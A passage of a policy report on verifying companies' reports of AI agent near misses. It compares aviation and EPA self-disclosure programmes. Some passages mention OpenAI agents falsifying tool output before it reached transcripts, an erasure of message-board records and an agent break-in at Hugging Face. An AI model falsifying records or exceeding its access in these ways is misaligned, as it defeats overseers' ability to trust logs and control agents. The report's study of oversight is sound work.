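Nobody can check a report if the company did not keep the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep three kinds:

- Activity logs hold everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including users' requests, web pages, written reasoning and actions. Each entry needs a time and identifiers for the session and the model.
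- System documentation covers how the developer trained the model, which version was running and what had changed since the last one.
- Tool records cover what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, whose credentials the agent used and any errors.

A company would put only the less sensitive parts in its report and keep the rest for investigators who ask. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If the freight company recognised a near miss on day 45, the developer's copy might be gone. The freight company could keep its own logs, but it may never have received the model's full reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases, which would seem to cover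 a bookkeeping agent.

Reconstructing events from the logs takes further work. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. In tests its estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Running the agent again may not show what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent combines tools, data and other agents as it works, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Its behaviour can vary from run to run, and a misleading instruction may vanish from its context soon afterwards. Sometimes every component works as intended and the failure comes only from how they interact. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want companies to save the full context at the time, though how much activity to log before and after an incident is still an open question.

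An investigator must also connect each action to a particular agent and to whoever was operating it. OpenAI's agents gave themselves names on the message board, and METR mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project until its third visit. A deployer could have a more ordinary version of this problem if three bookkeeping agents shared one login, because the payment system would record the login but not which agent used it. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the identity behind every use of a tool, including whether the agent had its own permissions or a user's, and who delegated the task. GovAI wants regulators to require more reliable attribution of agents.

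Logs complete enough for an investigation will contain customers' data and trade secrets. European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, while an investigator wants complete logs. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative, with enough reports in each category to conceal who filed them. Such reports would give an outsider less to check. The researchers also warn that somebody might attack a company just to force it to reveal secrets in the resulting report, or file invented reports to work out from published totals what happened to a competitor.

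The experts who check a report also have to be paid. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. It took no fee, and its report gives no cost for its own staff or for the OpenAI employees who helped. There seem to be no published figures for the cost of checking a near miss at an ordinary deployer. A case with one agent and one transcript would need far less computing, but a person would still have to learn how the company's systems worked. Few deployers could expect a nonprofit to do this for free.

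If the reporting company bears these costs, they raise c in the rule from the first section. In that section's safe-harbour example, a check that cost the company more than $30,000 extra would make staying silent cheaper than reporting again.

### Why a near miss is harder to check than an accident

Hugging Face investigated the break-in itself, with help from outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. METR could therefore compare Hugging Face's account with OpenAI's. For example, Hugging Face said that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts matched this.

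When the freight company's clerk blocks a wrong payment, all the evidence stays inside the company. METR's random test worked because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so a gap in one could be found by checking the other. An investigator with a single log has nothing to compare it with. The model's developer might have a second copy, if it stores the customer's data and the investigator asks in time.

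An accident also proves that harm was possible. For a near miss, the investigator has to judge what would have happened if the clerk had been on holiday. The bank might have queried the payment, or the supplier might have returned the money. Without contradicting the log, a company that wants credit for candour may be able to describe a trivial error as a narrow escape, and one that fears losing customers may be able to describe a narrow escape as proof that its safeguards work.

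### How liability discourages investigation

A thorough investigation produces evidence that other people can use in court. The closest precedent for AI agents is insurance against hacking. When an insured company discovers a breach, it calls a hotline and the insurer sends a lawyer, called a breach coach, who brings in forensic firms and public relations consultants. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that AI insurers copy much of this arrangement because it gets experts working quickly.

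But the same paper warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit liability. Companies then suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites earlier research that found this in cyber insurance and says there is no reason to think AI will be different, though it does not estimate how common the practice is. In the United States, a company can often withhold material that its lawyers commissioned to prepare for a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to put lawyers in charge of an investigation.

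Besides METR and Redwood, OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike and other outside advisers to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. However, the break-in was already public by then.

Insurers, by contrast, can encourage companies to record and investigate incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers require customers to log near misses and to provide a structured forensic report before a major claim is settled. The second requirement would never apply to a near miss, which produces no claim. Investigating would also still carry a liability risk. If the freight company investigates the blocked payment thoroughly and a similar payment goes through six months later, its own report will show that it knew about the weakness.

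### Cheaper ways to check

Nobody could repeat METR's investigation for every near miss, so whoever receives the reports will have to decide how much checking each one gets, as software maintainers do when they receive too many poor vulnerability reports.

Auditors could check a random sample of reports. If they check 5%, they have about a 64% chance of examining at least one misleading report from a company that filed 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if the company filed just one. Even a 5% chance of being checked could deter lying if the penalty were heavy. But audits of reports cannot find events that nobody reported. Auditors could sample companies' raw logs instead, although near misses may be rare in them. If one transcript in 10,000 contained a near miss, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including one.

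Tamper-resistant logs would make it hard for a company, or an agent, to change a record later without leaving a sign. They would probably have exposed an erasure like the one on 6 July, but they would not have restored the messages unless a protected copy existed. They also would not catch an entry that was false from the start. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified the output of their tools before it reached the transcript, so a tamper-resistant log would have preserved the false version. Such logs would also miss anything the company had not set its systems to record. Pustozerova and colleagues still regard efficient logging of this kind as an open research problem, partly because agents generate so much data.

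The third option is to investigate only serious reports. The Decoder reports that in July METR proposed that companies log all incidents and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or reviewing the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, and GovAI would include sufficiently serious near misses. This option saves the most money, but someone has to decide which reports are serious before they are investigated, and the first description comes from the company. Ranking reports by actual harm, for example, would have put the late-May activity at OpenAI near the bottom.

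## Aviation: immunity for crews and penalty waivers for airlines

Since 1976, people who work in US aviation have been able to report near misses to NASA and gain some legal protection by doing so. Shrishak's proposal for AI near misses drew on arrangements like this, but the protection goes to individuals. Under a separate programme, airlines that report their own violations can avoid a fine. A company that deploys AI agents is more like an airline than a pilot, and the airline programme has the more troubled record.

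### How a report passes through NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

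In response, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, agreed to pay NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators file reports, and anyone else may do so. The forms are designed for individuals, but an organisation can also send NASA copies of reports from its internal system.

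FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles each report. The form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA first screens the report for crimes and accidents, which it refers to the responsible agencies with the names still attached. For other reports, an analyst can use the strip to contact the reporter if anything is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes any other details that could identify the reporter or anyone named in the report. It sends urgent warnings to the FAA and others only after these details are removed. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. It also publishes a selection of reports in a public database.

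The reporter gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA won't ask NASA for the report and may not use it in an enforcement case, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence under these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
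- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but they can use the waiver to avoid a penalty only once in five years, as AIN's *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (2007) explains.

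The waiver protects pilots from a penalty for violations that the FAA may learn about from someone else. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller watches on radar therefore has good reason to file. If nobody else noticed, there is no penalty to waive, though filing still takes little effort and the FAA can't use the report against the pilot. The legal incentive is therefore weakest for events that only the reporter knows about, which include many near misses involving AI agents.

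The FAA chose NASA to run the reporting system because it expected people to report more freely to an agency that could not punish them. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. NASA also runs a version for railroads. One proposal for AI agents copies the design.

### Why the number of reports says little about safety

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. By 2025 it was receiving an average of 11,000 a month, or roughly 130,000 a year (AIN, 2025). *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (Wiles) describes a NASA notice that gave a lower figure of 100,000 a year. Reports rose about 27-fold because people became more willing to report and more kinds of worker joined in, not because flying became that much more dangerous.

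Nobody can convert these figures into a rate of near misses, because filing is voluntary and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify reports. Several people may also report the same event. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which covers a different programme for charter operators, counted 2,079 reports about 1,458 events. The figures also depend on which other programmes reporters can use. In February 2026 NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers, but many controllers can use a reporting programme of their own.

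A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. When charter crews filed fewer reports during 2025, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that the winter peak had passed, but cautioned that employees might have stopped taking part, AIN reported. Belgium's air traffic control provider receives 20 times as many incident reports as it did 15 years ago, and newmobility.news' *One million flights, zero serious incidents in Belgian skies* (2026) reports no serious incidents. Changes in definitions can also affect the number of reports. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, attributed a 2024 rise in cases of aircraft flying too close together partly to a new reporting category and partly to more reporting from Zurich.

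If a regulator or customer ranked AI deployers by the number of near misses they reported, a careful company would probably look worse than one that reported nothing. A company that expects this has a reason to stay silent even if it has legal immunity.

### Reports that start inside the airline

The Aviation Safety Action Program is meant to let airline employees admit violations without fear of legal or disciplinary punishment. The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement that covers one group of staff, such as pilots or mechanics. An employee reports a safety problem to the airline's programme manager, who forwards it to a committee with members from each party. The committee decides whether to accept the report and what the airline or the employee should do to correct the problem.

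The airline gains information that might otherwise never reach a manager. By January 2009, 73 airlines had joined, according to *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The FAA learned much less. Its inspectors' quarterly summaries usually gave the number of reports but not their subjects, and some airlines kept reporting the same problems with the same proposed remedies.

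The audit arose from the death of a contract mechanic in El Paso, who was killed in January 2006 while looking for an engine oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours, the pilots asked the committee to accept the accident into the programme, and it agreed after finding no intentional disregard for safety. The FAA's representative on the committee had once flown for the same airline, and later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint against the decision. The inspector general's auditors objected that accepting an accident gained nothing, because investigators would examine it anyway. Their argument supports limiting any safe harbour to companies or people who supply information that the authorities would otherwise lack.

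Airlines can lose reports altogether if they appear to punish the people who file them. Many pilots regarded extra training or test flights after a report as punishment, and disputes over how airlines treated reporters led pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways to leave the programme. Delta's pilots left in December 2006 and returned only in January 2009, at the FAA's urging.

### How an airline avoids a fine

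In the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, the airline itself is the reporter. FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024) lists five conditions for accepting a disclosure:

- The airline notified the FAA immediately, no more than 24 hours after it detected the apparent violation and before the FAA learned of it by other means.
- The violation was neither intentional nor reckless.
- It does not raise a reasonable question about whether the airline is qualified to operate.
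- The airline acted at once to stop the conduct, to the FAA's satisfaction.
- The airline has a "comprehensive fix", or is developing one, with a schedule and a later self-audit to check that it works.

The airline normally follows its first notice with a written report within ten business days. The report must identify root causes and name the people responsible for the fix. An FAA inspector reviews the disclosure, and a senior manager must agree to accept it. The inspector then monitors the repairs until both officials sign off. If they do, the FAA takes no action against the airline and protects the records from public release.

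An airline that fails the conditions can end up worse off than if it had said nothing. When the FAA rejects a disclosure, it investigates the violation and may use the whole disclosure as evidence. In the rule from the first section, a successful disclosure removes the fine from R, the expected loss after reporting, but the airline has to allow for the chance of rejection. It also has to pay for the analysis, the fix and the audit, although a responsible airline would pay for some of this anyway.

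The 24-hour deadline is strict compared with the weeks OpenAI took to report the Medicare break-in. A similar deadline for AI companies would encourage faster reporting, but a deployer often needs more than a day to work out what an agent did. The FAA handles this problem by accepting a brief first notice of an *apparent* violation, and it closes the file if the facts later show that the airline broke no rule.

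The programme's biggest limitation as a model for agent near misses is that its incentive to report is a waiver of penalties for violations. Aviation has detailed rules on maintenance, crew numbers and equipment, so an airline can break one without hurting anybody, and the waiver gives it a reason to report. The wrong payment that the freight company's clerk blocked probably broke no regulation, so the company has no fine to avoid by reporting, and it still fears losing customers.

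Since 2008, 98% of the carriers that operate under the FAA's main airline rules have taken part in the programme, according to DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014). FAA inspectors visit these carriers regularly, and the carriers need the FAA's permission to fly, so they have reason to expect that violations will be discovered. *Aviation Safety*, by GAO, the research arm of Congress, found that worries about sanctions and the cost of equipment deterred full participation in voluntary aviation programmes generally, especially among smaller carriers. Most companies that deploy AI agents have no equivalent of an FAA inspector.

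The promise of leniency may have some force even though the FAA describes its circular as guidance, not law. In 2009, a federal appeals court ruled for a person who had claimed immunity under the disclosure policy (AviationPros, *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*, 2009).

### Southwest Airlines

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the disclosure programme while still flying aircraft it should have grounded. This is the clearest aviation case of strategic reporting, in which a company serves its own interests by choosing what, when or how to report.

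After an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight in 1988, the FAA later required regular inspections of older 737s for cracks. Southwest said it discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed some of these inspections and told its FAA maintenance supervisor the next day. FAA rules called for grounding the 46 affected aircraft, but according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), the supervisor let them fly and encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March.

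Southwest said it had by then inspected or grounded all the aircraft. But in the eight days after it first told the FAA, it flew them 1,451 times, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Some of the aircraft stopped several times at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect them, it found cracks in five.

Southwest promptly and truthfully reported the missed inspections, but it falsely claimed that the danger had ended. An inspector could have checked that claim by comparing a list of aircraft with the flight schedule. The FAA supervisor, who was best placed to check, already knew about the flights and had allowed them, according to two other FAA inspectors and Southwest officials. Southwest's manager for disclosures had worked under the same supervisor at the FAA and joined the airline only two weeks after leaving the agency.

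The disclosure did not lead to a lasting fix either. Southwest violated four safety directives eight times between December 2006 and the 2008 review, and the FAA kept accepting its proposed solutions. Each time the FAA accepted a disclosure, Southwest avoided a penalty that might have made a proper fix worth paying for.

The two inspectors made the case public. An internal FAA review had found the supervisor complicit in April 2007, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. After one inspector raised concerns, the FAA suspended that inspector's oversight duties for five months because of an anonymous complaint that was never substantiated. By the time Congress held hearings in April 2008, the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine. The Daily Herald called the fine a record, and Southwest said it would appeal.

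The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and the airline, and an FAA culture of treating airlines as customers. A body that receives AI reports will be tempted to treat companies the same way, as METR was at OpenAI, if it depends on their goodwill for reports. Separating the recipient from the regulator, as NASA's system does, prevents a friendly inspector from waiving a fine, but it also means that nobody who receives the reports can ground an aircraft.

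### What the auditors found later

After the Southwest case, the FAA required a senior manager to approve each disclosure before an inspector could accept or close it. A 2012 law required the agency to confirm that a newly disclosed violation did not have the same root causes as an earlier one.

In a 2014 follow-up audit of the disclosure programme, the inspector general's auditors found that managers often lacked the information to do this job. They visited ten randomly chosen airlines and interviewed 53 FAA inspectors, none of whom took part in identifying root causes, although FAA guidance said they should. Of 110 disclosures sampled, 77 contained no details of any inspection to confirm the fix, and 42 lacked enough information to show that the fix was in place and working. Three of the ten airlines had skipped the self-audits altogether.

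These gaps made repeat violations hard to spot. At one major airline, a new inspector accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Most offices relied on inspectors' memories to catch repeats, even though staff changed often.

The auditors also found cases where the programme seemed to work. In 2011, an airline disclosed that it had flown an aircraft four times with a battery past its shelf life. The airline analysed the mistake, traced it to the system for tracking parts, and reported no more such incidents after correcting that system. Supporters of disclosure hope for this kind of benefit, which came more from the analysis than from the original report.

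The current rules answer some of the criticism. The online form now has a section for root causes, and the FAA can warn an airline that it will reject further disclosures about a problem that keeps returning. The FAA also cut the link between disclosure records and its enforcement database in October 2015, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). Oversight can still fail, however. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* describes further failures at the FAA office that supervised Southwest between 2018 and 2020, including interference by senior officials, though these were not about the disclosure programme.

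### Denmark before and after legal protection

Denmark provides the closest thing to a test of legal protection, because people counted reports before and after it changed its law. Before the change, air traffic controllers feared punishment for reporting that they had let two aircraft get too close together. In 2000 the head of their association described the problem on national television. Parliament passed a new law in 2001, and it took effect that August.

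Danish law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report specified events or risk a fine. A person who reports within 72 hours gets immunity from prosecution and discipline, unless the event was an accident or involved sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

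Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before, according to GAIN, an international network of airlines, unions and regulators. This 65-fold increase is misleading because the two years' reports covered different kinds of events. Reports of aircraft getting too close together rose about threefold, from 15 to between 40 and 50. All 15 of the earlier reports were apparently of this kind, so most of the new reports must have concerned other events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), which was presented at an international conference.

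Even the threefold increase cannot be credited to immunity alone, because reporting became a legal duty at the same time, with published lists of what to report. Naviair, the air traffic control provider, also wrote to every controller, held briefings, introduced electronic forms and set up a department with six investigators, who shared their findings with the people who had filed reports. Actual losses of separation could also have become more common, though a tripling in a single year seems unlikely.

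The law probably also encouraged reports because pilots and controllers often see the same event and both have to report it. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps immunity only by reporting it too. Anyone considering staying silent therefore has to guess whether the other person will report.

In 1997, freedom of information law forced the Danish regulator to reveal the contents of reports. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the regulator, says that airlines and other operators protested, and that by 1998 reports had fallen to half their 1996 number. It mentions no change in penalties over those two years, so the fall suggests that exposure can deter reporting even when punishments stay the same, although two annual totals are weak evidence. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) describes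 similar drops in reporting elsewhere after court cases or other proceedings threatened to expose reporters.

After the reports showed a problem with aircraft entering runways without permission, the regulator ran a safety campaign and traced most cases in private flying to one airport with a complicated layout. Reported cases among private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to nine by 2006. Total reports stayed at about 3,700 a year, so the fall was probably not due to a general loss of interest in reporting.

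### European law: a duty to report and limits on punishment

The Danish exclusions for sabotage and gross negligence reflect "just culture", which GAIN defines as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel encouraged to provide safety information but know where the line falls between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Because some unsafe acts are deliberate or reckless, GAIN rejects a promise never to blame anyone.

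Most European countries once lacked this protection, and Eurocontrol, which coordinates the continent's air traffic, blamed its absence for poor incident reporting, according to FlightGlobal. A 2003 EU directive required member states to set up compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting systems like Denmark's. Regulation 376/2014 replaced it with rules that have applied directly across the EU since November 2015.

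The regulation covers any event that endangered an aircraft or a person, or could have if left uncorrected, including near misses. Aviation workers in listed roles must report specified events within 72 hours. Their employer must then tell the national authority within 72 hours of learning of an event, and must follow up with an analysis if it finds a safety risk. Workers can also report directly to the authority, so an airline that withholds a report cannot be sure the event will stay secret.

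In return, employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and authorities must generally not bring legal proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn about only through the reports. Criminal law still applies, and the protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Some organisations do not keep these promises even though they are written into law. *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*, a white paper, argues that establishing just culture within an organisation still takes motivation and skill.

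The European system requires an airline to report even if it expects no credit and no fine that could be waived, whereas the FAA's disclosure programme lets the airline decide whether a report is worthwhile. Most of the European system's protection from punishment goes to the people whose reports the airline passes on.

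## US environmental law: lower penalties for companies that report themselves

Since December 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces US federal environmental law, has let companies avoid most or all of the fine for a violation if they find it themselves, report it promptly and fix it. Its Audit Policy offers much the same deal as the one available to an airline that misses an inspection. It is probably the best-measured safe harbour for companies. Economists have worked out when such a deal should induce a company to report, and researchers have checked what companies reported and how inspectors treated them afterwards.

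### The terms of the deal

Fines for environmental violations generally have two parts. One punishes the company according to the severity, or "gravity", of the violation. The other takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the law, such as the price of a filter it never installed. According to the EPA, a company can avoid the whole gravity part if it meets nine conditions:

- It found the violation systematically, through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
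- The law did not already require the monitoring that revealed the violation.
- It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
- It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation, either alone or with a third party's help.
- It corrected the violation and repaired any damage, in most cases within 60 days.
- It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
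- The violation caused no serious harm, did not present an imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an earlier order or settlement.
- It cooperated with the agency.

A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still avoids 75% of the gravity part of the penalty. The EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution of a company that meets the applicable conditions, and it does not routinely ask for audit reports. The EPA can still collect the money the company saved by not complying, because otherwise a company could profit by breaking the law on purpose and then reporting itself.

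The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent of the company has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. If a technician notices a leak and tells nobody, the company can lose its waiver before any manager knows about the leak. The company therefore has a reason to make it easy for staff to report problems. This indirect pressure may be useful because, according to Angelucci and Han's work on corporate crime, schemes that reward employees for reporting are rare, while schemes for companies often also protect the employees involved.

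The condition about danger could exclude the near misses that a regulator most needs to hear about. A chemical tank that almost ruptured beside a school harmed nobody, but it may well have presented an imminent danger.

The policy has changed little since the EPA reissued it as *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) and lengthened the reporting deadline from 10 days to 21. The agency later replaced its older guidance with new answers to common questions (EPA, 2021), and it was still offering the same terms in mid-2026. The EPA may also waive the part of a fine that recovers what the company saved by not complying, if that amount is insignificant (Kelley Drye, *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*). In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted its own self-disclosure policy for nearly all corporate crime except antitrust offences (McDermott, *DOJ or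 OIG?*), so the general approach is spreading.

Companies now file most disclosures through an online system, which can quickly settle routine failures to report hazardous chemicals. For most other violations, the EPA sends an acknowledgement but doesn't decide whether the company qualifies unless the agency later considers enforcement action. A company that discloses an illegal discharge may therefore go years without knowing whether it has earned the waiver.

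### Why a regulator would offer it

The standard theory comes from Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let r be the certain penalty for an offender who reports, p the chance that the authority examines one who doesn't, and s the penalty if it does. The argument takes two lines:

1. An offender who stays silent pays p × s on average, so reporting is at least as cheap when r ≤ p × s.
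2. If the authority sets r = p × s, breaking the law costs the same as before, so deterrence does not change, but the authority no longer has to examine the offenders who report.

Suppose the fine is $1 million and inspectors visit one factory in ten. Offenders will report if the reduced penalty is $100,000 or less, since $100,000 is the expected fine for not reporting. If 200 of 1,000 factories break the rule and all 200 report, inspectors only have to visit a tenth of the remaining 800, or 80 factories instead of 100. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they can pay a known sum instead of risking a much larger one.

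This is the decision rule from the first section without the cost of preparing a report or the private benefits of filing one. Kaplow and Shavell's version shows that leniency works only if there is enforcement. If inspections stop, p falls to zero and even a small penalty for reporting deters companies from doing it. The regulator therefore has to keep inspecting companies that report nothing, even if most of them are innocent.

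Self-reporting may also lead to earlier repair. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) summarises work by the economist Robert Innes, who pointed out that companies that report also clean up, while those that stay silent do so only if they are caught. If damage grows over time, it may be worth setting the penalty for reporting below p × s so that more companies report. But a lower penalty also makes violations cheaper, so companies may take less care to prevent them. Innes also found that self-reporting can reduce the effort companies put into avoiding detection.

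For an agent near miss, early repair is probably a more valuable benefit than savings on inspections. The regulator would save little because it would not have made those inspections anyway. A company that fixed a faulty approval step in March, however, could prevent a wrong payment in June.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a large factory may have to search hard to find out whether it has broken the law. Occidental Petroleum estimated that it had to monitor 140,000 possible leak points at four plants in Texas.

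Searching for violations can also expose a company to fines. During a review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, the Coors Brewing Company discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the emissions without the company's review. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) uses the case to introduce a problem that ordinary fines cannot solve. An audit creates documents that investigators can demand and employees can leak, so a company that looks for violations is more likely to be punished for those it leaves unfixed.

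One of their examples gives a company a 15% chance of detection if it has not investigated and a 30% chance if it has. Add an invented fine of $1 million for a violation that does $300,000 of harm. The company's choice depends on how much the repair would cost:

| Cost of repair | What the company does if it investigates | Company's gain from investigating, before audit costs | Society's gain, before audit costs |
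|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | Leaves the problem alone | −$150,000 | $0 |
| $100,000 | Fixes it | $50,000 | $200,000 |

When the repair costs $400,000, the company would rather risk the fine, so the investigation only raises its expected fine from $150,000 to $300,000. When the repair costs $100,000, the company gains from finding the problem, but much less than society does. If the audit costs $60,000, the company won't do it, even though society as a whole would be $140,000 better off if it did.

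Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic remedy is to fine companies more heavily if they have not investigated, so that investigating no longer raises the expected fine. Because regulators can rarely see how thoroughly a company investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico propose using indirect evidence. A regulator could, for instance, impose a smaller fine when it caught the company through the company's own documents. It could also add a penalty for harm that the company would have fixed if it had investigated. The Audit Policy is narrower, since a company that investigates thoroughly but does not report gets no reduction when inspectors find its audit.

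The freight company would face the same problem if it searched a year of logs for payments the clerk blocked. A promise of leniency for reported near misses would not help unless it also covered those the company found and decided not to report.

### Mostly paperwork

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, which covered about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 cases that the EPA brought through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that companies disclosed, but only 17.0% of violations in the other cases. Companies rarely disclosed actual emissions, though the EPA used to cite the number of disclosures as evidence that its policy worked.

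A missing report can still be serious, for example if firefighters do not know that a building contains acid. The researchers therefore compared fines, using the amounts proposed before any reduction for disclosure. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and about $527,000 in its court cases. Fines are an imperfect measure of severity, but the large gap suggests, as the types of violation do, that disclosed violations tended to be less serious.

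The case of GTE, a telephone company, shows why companies found it attractive to disclose paperwork violations. GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. This failure had saved it only $52,264, so the EPA would collect only that amount after waiving a gravity penalty of $2.38 million.

Let F be the total fine, x the gravity share, and p the chance of detection. A company that qualifies for a full waiver pays F(1 − x) if it reports and pF on average if it stays silent. Reporting is cheaper when x is greater than 1 − p, whatever the size of the fine. For GTE, x was about 98%, so reporting was cheaper if the chance of detection was above roughly 2%. For a factory that saved a lot of money by not treating its waste water, x might be only half, and reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of detection was above 50%.

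Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation against others. Paperwork violations may be easier to find. Companies may fear that neighbours will sue over emissions they disclose, and the EPA's waiver does not prevent such lawsuits. Some companies may have disclosed trivial violations to distract inspectors from worse ones. Nobody knows how many companies found serious violations and quietly fixed them, a good result that would not appear in the EPA's records.

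Companies had disclosed violations at roughly 28,000 facilities by 2020, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*. That total does not show how many violations were serious. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's early sample, 72% of violations fell under a single law, which requires companies to tell authorities about hazardous chemicals.

A scheme for AI agents could easily fill up with minor reports in the same way. Deployers would have little to lose by reporting that an agent tried to open a forbidden folder and got an error message, but much more to lose by reporting that it nearly sent a customer's money to a stranger. A recipient that judged the scheme by the number of reports would overestimate how well it was working.

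### Few companies report, and inspections may explain which ones do

Stafford's 2007 study covers about 631,000 facilities that handle hazardous waste. Only 325 of them, or about 0.05%, disclosed an environmental violation of any kind in 2001. Regulators found hazardous-waste violations at about 1% of the facilities after inspecting only 3%. Inspectors do not choose facilities at random, so the uninspected ones may have had fewer violations. But if even 2% of those had a violation, more than 12,000 facilities could have disclosed one, and at most 325 of them did.

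Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had inspected them in more of the previous five years. Regulators had not inspected nearly 90% of facilities in any of those years, and these facilities were less likely to disclose. Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts this, since a higher p raises the expected penalty for not reporting. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel also found, in *Coerced Confessions* (2008), that facilities were more likely to disclose after recent enforcement.

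*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, however, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made disclosure more likely, although large companies disclosed more than small ones. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law. The choice of comparison group may partly explain this result. Inspectors probably caught many of the companies in that group, so it would have had many inspections even if inspections do encourage other companies to report.

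Stafford also compared two kinds of state law. Some states gave companies immunity from civil penalties for violations they disclosed. Others gave them a legal privilege that kept audit documents out of court. Immunity roughly doubled a typical facility's chance of disclosing, from about 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, while privilege had no clear effect. Among large waste producers, the effect of immunity was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Protection from fines may therefore encourage more reporting than secrecy does, but disclosure remained rare even with immunity.

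Nearly all the main US airlines take part in the FAA's disclosure programme, but they can expect regular inspections. The typical waste facility had less than a 2% chance of being inspected in a given year, and a company that deploys AI agents is more like the waste facility than the airlines.

### What happened after companies reported

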